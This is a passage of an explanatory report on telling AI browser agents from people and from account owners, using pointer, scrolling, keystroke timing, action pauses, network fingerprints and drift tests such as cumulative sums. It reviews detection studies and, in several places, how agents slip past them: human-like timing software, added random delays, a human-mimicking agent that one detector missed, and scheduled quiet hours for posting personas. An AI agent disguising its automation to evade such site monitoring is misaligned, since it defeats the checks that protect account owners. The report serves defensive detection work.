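The students' scrolls lasted longer than most agents' and varied more in duration. ChatGPT Agent was the exception on length. Its scrolls were longer on average than the students' in both time and distance, so a rule that treats long scrolls as human would have missed one of the best-known agents. People can also make a page jump, for instance by clicking a link to a heading further down, so a single jump is weak evidence of an agent. Repeated jumps of the same distances with zero duration, as seen with Skyvern, are much stronger evidence.

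### How much the 0.999 means

The near-perfect score depended on testing the classifier on the same three tasks it had trained on. Wang and colleagues also trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third.

| Task left out of training | F1, behaviour only | F1, behaviour and browser |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

The drop to 0.63 may be less serious for a bank than it looks, because the score covers all eight classes and so also falls when the classifier confuses one agent with another. In principle, the classifier could have labelled every student correctly and still scored 0.63. A bank's pages are unlike any of these tasks, so the bank would most need to know how often the classifier mistakes people for agents on an unfamiliar task. Wang and colleagues don't report this.

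Adding the browser details recovered most of the loss, but they may not help much with a customer's account. The local agents ran on one MacBook, one Windows laptop and one Linux desktop, while the students used their own machines, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the researchers' computers. Wang and colleagues warn that agents and people may share browser details in practice, even though they didn't in this experiment. An agent running in the account owner's browser would presumably have the same screen size and fonts as the owner.

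The people in the experiment were also an unusually uniform group, because undergraduates are mostly young and used to computers. A 75-year-old who types with one finger is probably even less likely to look like Browser Use, but someone who relies on a password manager and assistive software might look more like an agent than any of the students did.

Even for students, the test was too small to establish a very low false-alarm rate. The test set held about 109 sessions, a fifth of the 546. If the true false-alarm rate were 2.7%, the classifier would still get through all of them without a false alarm about one time in twenty, so even a perfect result can't rule out a rate that high. At a bank with 100,000 legitimate sessions a day, that would mean 2,700 false alarms a day. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 109 sessions came from at most 56 people. The same students were probably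 also in the training data, since Wang and colleagues describe only a simple 80–20 split.

The classifier can only assign the classes it was trained on, so it would have to label an eighth agent as one of the original seven or as a person. All seven agents differed strongly from the students, which suggests that many new agents would also look unlike people, but the experiment didn't test any. Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) later found in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that a published detector flagged every agent with default settings but missed one they had built to resemble a person.

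### The time needed for a verdict

To stop a takeover, a site has to detect it before the session ends. Wang and colleagues repeated their test using only the first 5 seconds of behaviour, then the first 10, and so on up to 180. The F1 score kept improving for about three minutes when they used behaviour alone, but levelled off after about one minute when they added browser details.

Most of the agents finished each task within three minutes, although Skyvern took up to ten minutes to book a flight. A detector that relied only on behaviour would often be most accurate just as the agent was finishing. A bank could still use the result by delaying the payment, or by asking for confirmation after an early sign such as an instant jump to the "Send" button.

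Wang and colleagues also compared FP-Agent with the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. They switched on two settings that block AI crawlers and similar bots, but six of the seven agents still completed the tasks. The exception was Manus, which Cloudflare lists in its directory of verified bots, so the block probably worked because Manus identified itself. Cloudflare also stopped some requests associated with Claude and Comet, but these came from the companies' servers, not from the browser doing the task.

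FP-Agent detected all seven, but the comparison heavily favours it. It had been trained on the same agents on the same website, whereas Cloudflare's free settings are mainly for crawlers that declare themselves. The test also left out Cloudflare's more advanced products. Cloudflare's *Introducing Precursor* describes one that judges behaviour over a whole session. Cloudflare argues that it is much harder for software to behave like a person consistently than to make one convincing pointer movement. This is plausible, but Cloudflare sells the product.

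### A second experiment with newer agents

Kang and colleagues reached a similar result with different people, pages and agents. They tested 30 people and six agents, with 30 runs per agent. A classifier that used 108 behavioural features and no network data matched the 100% accuracy mentioned earlier, identifying all six agents and the human visitors correctly.

Some agents, however, behaved differently than they had in FP-Agent. Wang and colleagues found that Claude for Chrome normally filled in a field without key presses and that ChatGPT Agent pasted text. In the newer experiment, the Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini agents entered text one character at a time and produced roughly 40 to 70 key presses in a session. Their pointers also moved a total of more than 150 pixels on the first set of pages. Kang and colleagues describe this as real movement from one click to the next, but total distance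 alone doesn't show whether the pointer passed through the points in between.

Skyvern changed in the opposite direction. It typed the last 20 characters of a long text in FP-Agent, but here it entered text without pressing any keys. The two teams used different versions of the agents and, in Claude's case, different products from the same company. A site therefore can't expect one description of how Claude types to fit every session that uses a Claude model.

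One page tested pointing with a button that appeared only when the pointer was over the panel containing it. A site could copy this test. Of the six agents, only Browser Use and AutoGen, an open-source agent from Microsoft, clicked the button. But a person in a hurry might also miss it, and a bank has good reason not to hide buttons from its customers.

This experiment had even less human data than FP-Agent. The classifier made no mistakes on the 30 human sessions, but with so few sessions the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers had them use the team's laptop, so the recordings don't reflect the range of mice, trackpads and keyboards that customers use. Kang and colleagues add that their classifier may become less accurate as the agents change, and they didn't test it on later versions.

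### People, bots and agents

Many older detectors learned to distinguish people from bots, which were mostly simple scripts. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) examined how such detectors classify an AI agent. They trained four classifiers on 5,000 sessions from people and bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a browser-scripting framework. Claude performed ten kinds of task, including logging in, filling in forms and reading Wikipedia.

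| Classifier | Agent sessions labelled human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a more complex neural network | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost | 0% |

On average, the two neural networks gave an agent session only a 63% chance of being a bot. Agents were unlike both groups in the training data, so whether a network classified one as a bot was partly a matter of chance.

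Choudhary and colleagues then added agents as a third class. They trained three kinds of classifier ten times each, and none of the 30 runs confused an agent with a person or a bot. They conclude that the original problem arose because the detector had only two labels for three kinds of visitor.

That conclusion is partly right, but adding a third class also gave the classifiers their first examples of agents. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a two-class detector would catch agents too if its training data labelled them as bots. Much of the improvement may have come from the new examples rather than the new label. The separate label is still useful because a bank may want to block a script that is testing stolen passwords but allow a customer's agent to check a balance, and it can't do that if both are labelled "bots".

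They also dismiss XGBoost's perfect result as a coincidence because it depended on the absence of scroll events and pointer movement. But their three-class detectors relied on much the same absences, and it is hard to see why these would be a reliable sign of automation there but accidental in XGBoost's result.

### Two features, with some help

To find out how little a site needs to measure, the Munich team trained 9,401 classifiers on different combinations of one to five behavioural features. They also started with all 17 features and removed them one at a time. Two pairs were enough to catch every agent session:

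- **Pointer event rate and jumps before clicks.** The first is how many pointer movements the browser reports per second. The second is the share of clicks that follow a sudden pointer jump of more than 100 pixels. With this pair, 99.4% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as agents really were agents.
- **Pointer event rate and variation in click duration.** People hold the mouse button for a slightly different time at each click, whereas the agent's clicks hardly varied. With this pair, every session labelled as an agent was one.

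In both experiments, the agents' clicks lacked the continuous pointer path that a hand produces. In FP-Agent, the browser reported one pointer position just before each click. In the Munich recordings, it generally reported no movement before a click, so the researchers counted no jumps there.

With one of the features alone, the classifier labelled every session as an agent. It therefore also caught every agent, but only a third of its labels were correct because the three classes were the same size.

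The classifiers used more than two features, because every combination also included seven yes-or-no features, such as whether the session contained any key presses and whether the browser reported that a program was controlling it. These seven don't fully explain the results, since detection fell to 70% when the pointer event rate was the only other feature. But the study doesn't show that two behavioural measurements would be enough without them.

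The classifier needed about five features to separate all three classes well. This part of the result is less certain because the researchers simulated the bots, drawing their behaviour from statistical distributions based on earlier work. The classifier's accuracy on bots therefore depends on how realistic those distributions were.

A bigger concern is that the people and the agents were doing different tasks, so a classifier could have learned to tell the tasks apart instead of telling people from agents. The human data came from a public collection of mouse movements by people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. They moved a pointer almost constantly and didn't type or scroll, while Claude was filling in forms and reading articles.

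Choudhary and colleagues tried to rule out the difference in tasks as an explanation by removing the features most closely tied to the task, such as typing speed and scrolling. With the nine remaining features, the classifiers still caught every agent. This suggests that the result didn't depend on typing speed or scrolling, but the task also affects pointer movement. Someone reading a long article may leave the mouse still for a minute, so their pointer event rate could be much closer to the agent's than that of someone solving a puzzle. A fair test would have people and agents carry out the same tasks, as Wang and colleagues did.

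### What the automation layer contributes

The detectors in the Munich study responded to the way Playwright sends clicks and scrolls to the browser. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the detectors were identifying "automation pipelines" rather than "agent cognition", meaning any trace of how a language model thinks.

A physical mouse produces a long series of small movements, and a scroll wheel produces a series of signals. Playwright can instead instruct the browser to click an element or scroll to a position. The page receives the click or changes position but doesn't receive all the signals a hand would have produced on the way.

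The study's best evidence for this is that the detection rate stayed at 100% after the removal of all four features meant to capture a model's cycle of pausing, thinking and acting. These detectors didn't need those features, though pauses could still be useful. The rate also stayed at 100% when the agents' pointers followed paths recorded from people, because the software still delivered the actions in its own way.

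However, the study used only one model and one automation framework, so it can't show how much each contributes. Kang and colleagues come closer to isolating the software's effect. They ran AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the behavioural classifier still told all three apart. The difference must have come from the software around the model, which also determines how the agent reads a page.

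The source code of the open-source agents in FP-Agent supports the same conclusion. Skyvern's code types only the last 20 characters of a long text key by key. Browser Use's code specifies holding each key for 1 ms and leaving an 18 ms gap before the next, but the page recorded about 10 ms and 5 ms. Wang and colleagues think the browser was slow to process each key and then handled the waiting ones in quick succession. If so, the rhythm a site records depends on both the agent's code and the browser, and it might change on a slower computer.

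The model still has some influence, because it can choose between the tools that the software offers. In FP-Agent's forum task, every agent had instructions to type its reply and not paste it, but only Claude switched to pressing keys. The software pressed those keys less than a millisecond apart, so Claude's text entry looked no more human than before.

If a software update changes how an agent types or moves the pointer, a detector may need retraining to recognise the agent again. The Munich team expects its detector to miss agents that control a whole computer through its operating system. These agents may not leave the same gaps as agents that control a browser through Playwright.

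### Mouse movement and simpler bots

Researchers have more experience using mouse movement to defend against ordinary bots. *How Effective Is Mouse Dynamics Against Web Bots?* (*IEEE Access*, 2026) tested three defences on data from two websites that the researchers built. The attacks ranged from computer-generated movements to replays of movements a person once made.

The first defence was a set of machine-learning models. A random forest trained on labelled examples detected all the computer-generated movements. It also detected most replays of movements recorded on a different site, because the two sites' tasks differed in complexity. Models trained without labelled examples were poor at detecting these replays.

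The second defence, dynamic time warping, worked best when the replayed movement came from the same site. This method lines up two recordings even if one is faster than the other, then measures how far apart they remain. Suppose a pointer follows a slightly wavy path to the "Pay" button on Monday and the same path on Thursday, only 20% slower. Comparing the two moment by moment would show large differences, but after time warping they match almost perfectly. People don't repeat a movement that precisely, so the match suggests that Thursday's movement was a replay.

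The third defence, a simple rule about the pattern of clicks, helped against movements from a different site. No defence worked against everything, despite the perfect scores above. A random forest can detect one kind of artificial movement perfectly and still need another defence for a different kind. The article is about web bots in general, so its results don't directly give a detection rate for AI agents, but they show why a site shouldn't accept a human-looking pointer path as proof that a person is present.

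### People who retype machine text

Similarly, human typing does not show that a person composed the text. An account owner may ask a chatbot on their phone for a letter, then type it into a computer by hand.

Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, argues that keystroke timing can show that a person typed a text but not who composed it. He was responding to systems that try to catch students who submit AI-written essays. Some of these systems measure how irregular the typing is, using the coefficient of variation:

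variation = standard deviation of the intervals between keystrokes / average interval

If the intervals between keystrokes average 200 ms with a standard deviation of 190 ms, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) is 0.95. If software waits a random 30 to 80 ms between keystrokes, the average is 55 ms and the standard deviation is about 14 ms, so the coefficient is only about 0.26.

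Typing variation averaged 0.99 in 13,000 sessions of people writing essays and 0.15 in simulated machine typing. A threshold of about 0.27 separated the two groups perfectly. But all 34 sessions in which people copied out essays by a language model were also above the threshold, with the same average of 0.99.

Condrey also gives a mathematical version of the argument. It assumes that the detector has only the timing of the keys, that the timing depends on the characters and the typist's habits but not on whether the typist made up the words, and that the copied text contains the same characters as the composed text would. If so, composing and copying produce the same distribution of timings, and no calculation on the timings can tell them apart.

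The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the second assumption, which Condrey acknowledges is an idealisation. People stop to think while composing, so the important question is how much those pauses change the timing.

How much typing differs between composing and copying depends on the task. Cohen's d measures this by dividing the difference between two averages by the typical spread within each group. An earlier study of short fixed phrases found a Cohen's d of 1.28 between composing and copying. Condrey calculates that even the best possible detector would then be wrong about 26% of the time, if both groups were the same size and followed normal distributions. For the essays, Cohen's d was only 0.14, which gives an error rate of 47%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

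In practice, a simple classifier did a little better than that, mislabeling 39% of 71 essay sessions (37 composed and 34 copied). The sample is too small to be conclusive, and a detector that used the position of pauses within sentences might do better. But a site would need a far lower error rate before accusing anyone of copying.

Partial help from a machine is no easier to detect from typing rhythm. Condrey examined 1,446 sessions in which people wrote with suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Typing was no more regular among people who accepted at least half of the suggestions than among those who accepted fewer. He also tested software that generates human-like timings. Classifiers trained to tell people from simple automation accepted at least 99.8% of the software's sessions as human.

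Condrey suggests looking at how the text changes as someone writes it. A person who is composing may type a clause, delete half of it, rephrase it and then go back three sentences to insert a word. Someone who is copying mostly moves forward and fixes typing errors. To detect this difference, a site has to record the text at every stage as well as the timing, which Condrey estimates would take five to ten times as much storage as the text alone. The method would help more with an essay than with a two-line request to change a bank account number, because even an honest writer has little to revise in two lines.

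Timing can't identify who composed a text, but that matters less for detecting account takeover, because the site's operator mainly wants to know who is using the account. An owner who retypes a chatbot's letter may fail a writing-style check but should still pass a check of typing rhythm. A thief who retypes a chatbot's imitation of the owner's style might pass the writing-style check, but would type with a different rhythm from the owner's, which a keystroke profile has a reasonable chance of detecting if the message is long enough.

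## Pauses between actions and the order of actions

Keystroke timing deals in milliseconds. Agents also leave a coarser pattern, because a language model has to stop and compute before it can act.

### Two groups of gaps

An agent does nothing on a page while its model processes the page and generates the next action. The automation layer can then carry out that action almost instantly, and if the model outputs several actions at once, they follow one another in a burst. Choudhary and colleagues therefore predicted that the gaps between actions would fall into two groups, under one second within a burst and over one second while the model computes.

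Suppose a script on a bank's page records these gaps, in seconds, while an agent fills in a payment form:

0.05, 0.08, 2.6, 0.05, 0.07, 0.06, 3.1, 0.09, 2.4

The average is 0.94 seconds, which isn't close to any of the nine. A detector has to measure the shape of the distribution instead, for example with the bimodality coefficient:

coefficient = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Skewness measures how lopsided a set of numbers is, and kurtosis measures how much of its spread comes from extreme values. A bell curve has a coefficient of 0.33, and a set containing only two different values has a coefficient of 1. The longest gap here is about 60 times the shortest, so it makes sense to take logarithms first, which gives a coefficient of about 0.97. A high coefficient suggests two groups but doesn't prove it, because a single lopsided group can also score fairly high.

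People's gaps can also fall into two groups. For example, a customer may type an account number in one go, then spend ten seconds looking for the invoice. Mouse activity during the pause may be more telling than its length, since people often nudge the mouse or scroll a little while reading. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects website traffic, reports that agent sessions often have gaps of two to three seconds without any mouse activity. The people its model mistook for agents tended to open a page, click one link and leave, as many customers do when they check a balance.

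### Faster models and slow connections

A faster model shortens the long gaps. If the model in the example needed only 0.4 seconds to compute, every gap would fall below the one-second boundary, but the two groups would still be easy to tell apart. A site should look for the boundary in its own data and expect it to move when a company releases a new model.

The software around the model affects the timing of actions as much as the model does. An agent that requests one action at a time from the model pauses before every click, so it rarely acts in quick bursts except when it types. An agent may also slow down during a long task, because the model has more material to process at each step.

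Network delay affects the gaps differently depending on where it occurs. If the agent sends each screenshot to a distant server, the delay lengthens every long gap but not the short ones. A slow connection between the customer and the bank delays page loading, so a site should start timing when the page is ready. A script on the page can do this, but the bank's server can record only when each request arrives.

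### Telling 14 models apart

If models take different amounts of time to compute, their pauses might reveal which one is operating the browser. *Known By Their Actions* tested this with 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, two Gemini models and nine open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves. Each model received 1,050 tasks, which involved answering questions from Wikipedia and finding products on Amazon. All the models worked from screenshots through the same software.

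A script on each page recorded clicks, key presses, scrolls and page changes, but no pointer paths. The researchers reduced each session to 41 numbers, such as the average gap between clicks, the time before the first action, how far down the page the agent scrolled and how often it went back. They trained a classifier on half the tasks and tested it on a quarter.

The F1 score, averaged over the models, was between 0.73 and 0.79 on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The paper's headline figure of 96% is the score for one model, Seed 2.0 Lite, on one set. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.66 and 0.75.

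The classifier needed many events to reach that level of performance. An event in this table is a single action, such as a click, key press or scroll.

| Events observed | Average F1 | Models with F1 of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.5 of 14 |
| 30 | 0.41 | 5 of 14 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 8.5 of 14 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 13 of 14 |
| Whole session | 0.75 | 13.8 of 14 |

The model counts are averages over the four sets. Typing "Northfield Plumbing" and "240.00" into a payment form and clicking five times produces 30 events. By then the payment would have been sent, and the classifier would still misidentify the model more than half the time.

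Some of the models may also have been easy to recognise because they were bad at the tasks. UI-TARS, a small model built for operating screens, finished only 10 of 75 test questions on one set within its limit of 40 turns, but the F1 score for recognising it there was 0.90. Claude finished 72, and its F1 score was 0.69. The researchers found no significant correlation between accuracy and recognisability across all 14 models. Still, an agent that repeats actions without progress until its turns run out must leave an unusual trace, so better agents might be harder to tell apart.

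### What happens when the timing changes

The classifier relied mostly on timing. Its most useful features included how much the gaps varied, the average gap between clicks, and the time before the first action. Adding random delays between actions sharply lowered the existing classifier's F1 score, and longer delays lowered it further. Retraining on delayed sessions largely restored the score. The retrained classifier relied more on where the agent clicked, how often it followed links, and how many of its key presses were keys such as Enter and Tab.

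A busy server could also delay an agent's actions, even if no one is trying to hide anything. A classifier trained only on fast connections with little traffic might then misidentify the model.

Changing the order of actions had a similar effect. In one test, researchers told each of four models to make one short search, look at the results in the order shown, avoid going back and stop after choosing the best product. The existing classifier's F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.44, and retraining raised it to 0.96. Owners often give their agents instructions like these, and one such as "always compare three shops before you buy" could make a familiar agent look unfamiliar.

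The study assumes the site has already identified the visitor as an agent, so it includes no human sessions and gives no false-alarm rate for people.

### Adding network data to name the agent

Kang and colleagues, whose behavioural results appear in the previous section, tried to identify the whole agent product instead of the model. They also used three kinds of network evidence:

| Evidence | Accuracy, all visitors | F1, people | F1, Claude | F1, Gemini |
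|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests to the server | 86% | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Encryption handshake | 77% | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Request headers | 82% | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(The visitors also included three traditional crawlers, which the last two rows leave out because they don't run the script that records behaviour.)

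During the encryption handshake, in which a browser and a server agree on how to encrypt their connection, the browser lists the ciphers it prefers. Browser Use and Skyvern listed theirs in a different order from the other four agents, probably because of the computers they ran on. In 89% of Browser Use's requests, the headers (lines of description sent with each request) contained combinations that a normal browser wouldn't send. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had nearly identical network data, so only their timing and behaviour on the page distinguished them.

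Timing worked well for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT because each had its own pace. Claude was fast and consistent, Gemini was slow and even, and ChatGPT sent requests in short bursts with long pauses between them. Seven of ChatGPT's 30 runs took about 700 seconds, perhaps because it was waiting for confirmation or reasoning at length. But timing was worst at recognising people, who presumably varied more than any single agent.

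Behaviour alone already gave perfect results for a complete visit, so adding the network data could not improve them, but it helped at the start. After three requests, when a visitor had hardly done anything on the page, the combined classifier had an F1 score of just over 0.60. Timing alone stayed at around 0.30 for the first 30 requests, because a handful of gaps is too few to show a visitor's usual pace.

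The design of the test probably contributed to the perfect score. Visitors had to go through seven pages in a fixed order, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last task in all 30 runs. Kang and colleagues think they skipped it because they plan the whole route before they start, whereas AutoGen and Browser Use decide one step at a time. The classifier's features included which pages a visitor had opened, so a missing last page could have separated four of the six agents from people. Bank customers don't have a set list of pages to complete. The high network scores for people are also doubtful, since every participant used the same laptop.

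### Fields that appear unexpectedly

A site can change the page and time the response instead of waiting for an agent to pause. AgentShield, a detector by Ali, Karim and colleagues (2026), times visitors' reactions to form fields that appear unexpectedly.

Suppose a customer chooses "business account" and a box for a tax number opens underneath. A person looking at the form will usually notice it at once. An agent that took its screenshot before the box opened may carry on with its plan until it checks the page again. Nilforushan and colleagues describe the same weakness and suggest that small changes to the page during an action could expose the delay, provided that slow connections and assistive software don't cause many false alarms. Someone using a screen reader, for example, might not learn about the new box for several seconds.

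In its own tests, AgentShield flagged all 139 sessions by agents with default settings and none of the 11 human sessions. All 11 came from six of the paper's authors, security researchers who were filling in a form for their own experiment. With so few human sessions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 24%.

Nilforushan and colleagues also compared those human sessions with the default agents using one kind of evidence at a time. Pacing was informative, with an AUC of 0.95, but less so than typing and mouse movement, which both had AUCs of almost exactly 1. One of the clearest differences in the mouse data was the pause on a button before pressing it, which had a median of 58 milliseconds for people and 2.8 for the agents.

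### Accounts that only post

On a social network, an AI agent may run a persona, an account with a name and a character that mostly publishes posts and replies. If the agent posts through a programming interface, the network has no clicks or scrolls to measure, only the text and time of each post. A three-second pause can't be detected when posts are hours apart, so a detector would have to use the intervals between posts, the hours of activity and the speed of replies.

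None of the experiments above measured pauses or the order of actions in accounts run by AI agents, so we have no error rate for either. We can still work out what each could show.

Fast replies are probably the best evidence of an agent. At five keys a second, the average in the TypeNet data, a 60-word reply takes over a minute to type. If an account repeatedly answers new questions at that length within ten seconds, nobody is typing the answers. A person could be pasting them, though, as shop staff do for common questions about delivery. Slow replies aren't evidence of a person, because an operator can set an agent to check for messages once an hour.

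If an account posts at random times around the clock, the chance that 40 posts all miss a given six-hour stretch of the day is 0.75⁴⁰, or about 1 in 100,000. An account with no quiet hours therefore looks different from one person with a regular bedtime. But a nurse who alternates between day and night shifts may also post at every hour over a month. She still sleeps every day, so the detector should look for a long silence within each day instead of combining the whole month's posts. An operator can evade this check by having the agent stop posting for several hours each day.

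Scheduled posts make an ordinary account owner look automated. If a baker writes a week's posts on Sunday and schedules them for 8:00 each morning, software publishes them at perfectly regular intervals. The social network can avoid mistaking her for an agent if it has a record of when she wrote the posts, which it will if she used its own scheduling tool.

Shared accounts cause the opposite problem. When three volunteers all post from a football club's account, it has an uneven rhythm, several writing styles and no quiet hours. If the network can tell their devices apart, it could keep a profile for each. Otherwise it has to use one profile so broad that an intruder may fit it.

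### Model, software or owner

The pauses between an agent's actions depend on both the model and the software that runs it. *Known By Their Actions* tested six models in two different programs. A classifier trained and tested on the same program had an F1 score of about 0.80 to 0.83 at identifying the model. When it was trained on one program and tested on the other, the score fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, about what guessing would give. Training on both programs raised it to at least 0.74.

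Changing the software that runs the model on the server lowered the score much less. With three models, the score was about 0.83 to 0.84 when the classifier hadn't been trained on data from the new server software, and at least 0.94 when it had. The researchers didn't vary the computer hardware or its location, either of which could also change the pauses.

A classifier's performance also depends on the website. One trained on Wikipedia scored only 0.30 on Amazon, so a bank would have to collect its own examples, using the agents its customers use and the tasks they do.

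| Signal | What it mainly identifies |
|---|---|
| Long gaps while the model computes | The model and its software together |
| Short gaps within a burst | The surrounding software |
| Click positions, links followed, use of Enter and Tab | The model, if the site already knows the software |
| Encryption handshake and request headers | The browser and the computer it runs on |
| Late reaction to a new form field | That the operator is probably a machine |
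| Usual pages, hours and order of actions | Whether the session fits the owner's habits |

Only the last row requires a profile of the owner, and some evidence suggests such a profile would work. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Crichton and colleagues of 150,000 people over two years, which found that browsing habits are highly distinctive and change slowly over months. A single bank has much less data, because it can record only what its customers do on its own pages.

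An account owner might always check the balance, read the latest transactions and then pay a bill. A thief who goes straight to the payment page breaks that pattern, but so does the owner's agent if the owner has told it only to pay the bill.

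## Telling a takeover from the owner's own gradual change

A stored profile describes how the owner behaved when the site recorded it. People get faster at a password they type every day, buy new keyboards or develop arthritis, so after a while the owner may no longer fit the profile well. Micro-drift means small, lasting changes in typing or pointer statistics relative to that profile. Researchers rarely use the word and usually write about changes in keystroke or mouse dynamics. They call a profile's loss of accuracy "template ageing".

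### Four kinds of change

| Cause | What the measurements do | What would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Age, practice or a slow illness | Move gradually, mostly in one direction | A long history of sessions |
| A new device or an injury | Jump once and stay there | Device details, or asking the owner |
| Fatigue or stress | Move for hours or days, then return | Waiting for later sessions |
| Another operator | Jump at once | A check that an intruder can't pass |

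In a single session, an owner with a broken wrist can look identical to a thief. Checking whether the old pattern returns over several sessions helps tell them apart. An injury or a new keyboard replaces the old pattern, at least for some weeks. After a takeover, the owner usually keeps signing in, so the account alternates between two patterns unless the thief has locked the owner out. An owner who uses a desktop at work and a laptop at home also produces alternating patterns, so alternation alone doesn't prove a takeover.

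### How quickly profiles go stale

The clearest measurements come from people typing passwords. For *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, 85 people typed 40 assigned passwords four times each, once a week for eight weeks. The researchers compared this typing with newer and older profiles. The table gives equal error rates for their most accurate method, a neural network, and for a simple distance measure that works much like the deviation score in the section on typing rhythm.

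| Age of the profile | Neural network | Simple distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same week | 14.6% | 21.0% |
| 1 week | 18.4% | 24.2% |
| 3 weeks | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| 7 weeks | 25.5% | 33.1% |

The network's error rate rose by 3.8 percentage points in the first week and by about 1.2 a week after that. Some of the early rise may therefore come from ordinary day-to-day differences in typing. The network had the lowest error rate at every profile age, so a site can choose its method by accuracy on fresh data and decide separately how often to renew profiles. But an equal error rate assumes that the site resets its threshold as the profile ages. A site that keeps its original threshold could get a very different mix of false alarms and missed intruders.

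In the fifth week, a COVID-19 lockdown forced the volunteers to switch from university computers to their own. The switch raised the chance of a wrong decision by only about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for each week that passed. The 0.5 is an average, so the new keyboard could still have changed a few people's typing rhythm a lot.

Practice probably explains much of the ageing of typing profiles. Ayotte, Banavar and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Intra- and Inter-user Variance in Password Keystroke Dynamics*, analysed recordings of 51 people who each typed the password ".tie5Roanl" 400 times over eight sessions. By the last session, they typed it 29.8% faster on average, or almost a second faster. The timing of rare key pairs, such as "e" followed by "5", changed most, while hold times hardly changed. Hold times may therefore be better evidence when a profile is old.

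Everyday typing may change more slowly because people have already practised it for years. Ayotte and colleagues describe a study that followed 30 Italian speakers for a year and a half. Their old profiles still rejected only 6.67% of their own samples and accepted 1.84% of impostors' samples. The way an owner types a password they have used since 2019 would presumably change more like everyday typing than like the typing of ".tie5Roanl".

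Researchers disagree about whether ageing mostly causes false alarms or missed intruders. Ayotte and colleagues expect false alarms, because the owner moves away from the profile while a stranger has no reason to move towards it. But Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi (2012), in *Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems*, found the opposite in the same recordings. With a fixed profile, the system rejected owners less often in later sessions and accepted impostors more often. The volunteers who served as impostors had been practising the same password, so they were improving too. A thief who has just bought a password has had no such practice, so false alarms are the more plausible result in real takeovers, as Ayotte and colleagues expect.

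Pointer profiles lack a comparable error curve. Mouse researchers have mostly built methods that adapt to change, without measuring how much accuracy a fixed profile loses. Subash and colleagues reviewed 81 articles and concluded that current typing and mouse systems can't adapt to changing behaviour, which seems too broad for typing, given the updating methods described below.

The closest long-running test, *FETA* (2022), used touchscreens. Its 68 participants swiped through feeds and pictures in 31 sessions, and the system recognised them about equally well in early and late sessions. But the test measured accuracy separately within each period, so it doesn't show whether a profile from the first session would still fit the same person in the thirty-first.

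There is evidence that people's writing style changes, but not of how quickly verification gets worse as a result. Doshi and Li examined computer science papers as well as the Discord messages. In the papers, their measure of chatbot-era style rose 15% by mid-2023 and then fell 12% from its peak. The average ended up roughly where it started, but individual authors may not have. Doshi and Li didn't test verification, so a site can't use their results to decide how often to renew a writing profile.

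### The cumulative-sum test

If an owner's typing slows by one standard deviation, almost every session will still pass a check on its own, because sessions normally vary by about that much. Twenty slow sessions in a row are much harder to put down to chance. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up these small deviations:

S = max(0, previous S + z − k), with an alarm when S rises above h

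Here z is how many standard deviations the session lies above the owner's average. The test subtracts an allowance, k, each time so that ordinary variation doesn't build up, and it sets S to zero whenever S would be negative. A second total, with the sign of z reversed, detects changes in the other direction. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to detect quickly.

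Take the imaginary owner from the section on typing rhythm, whose press-to-press latency averages 140 ms with a standard deviation of 35 ms. With k = 0.5, four sessions might go like this:

| Session | Latency | z | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147 ms | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 182 ms | 1.2 | 0 + 1.2 − 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 161 ms | 0.6 | 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 196 ms | 1.6 | 0.8 + 1.6 − 0.5 | 1.9 |

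None of these sessions is unusual, but S has started to rise. With h = 5, the test takes about ten sessions to raise an alarm after a lasting shift of one standard deviation. The next table compares it with a simpler test that raises an alarm when any single session is more than three standard deviations from the average. Both tests detect changes in either direction.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Cumulative sum (k = 0.5, h = 5) | One session at a time |
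|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 sessions | 370 sessions |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The cumulative sum is much better at detecting small shifts, but it can take too long to stop a thief, who can empty the account in one session. For a customer who banks once a week, a shift of one standard deviation would take more than two months to raise an alarm.

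S usually stays below the alarm threshold of 5 in a thief's first session, even if the thief types very differently from the owner. If the thief's typing is four standard deviations from the owner's average, the first session adds about 3.5 to S. Assuming a bell curve and that S starts at zero, the chance of an alarm in that session is about 7%. The single-session test would catch the same thief in that session about 84% of the time, so it makes sense to run both. Together they would raise a false alarm at worst about once every 200 sessions.

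False alarms would probably be more frequent in practice, because the figures assume that the site knows the owner's true average and that sessions vary independently. A site may have only ten sessions from which to estimate the average, and an owner with a bad cold may type slowly in every session for a week.

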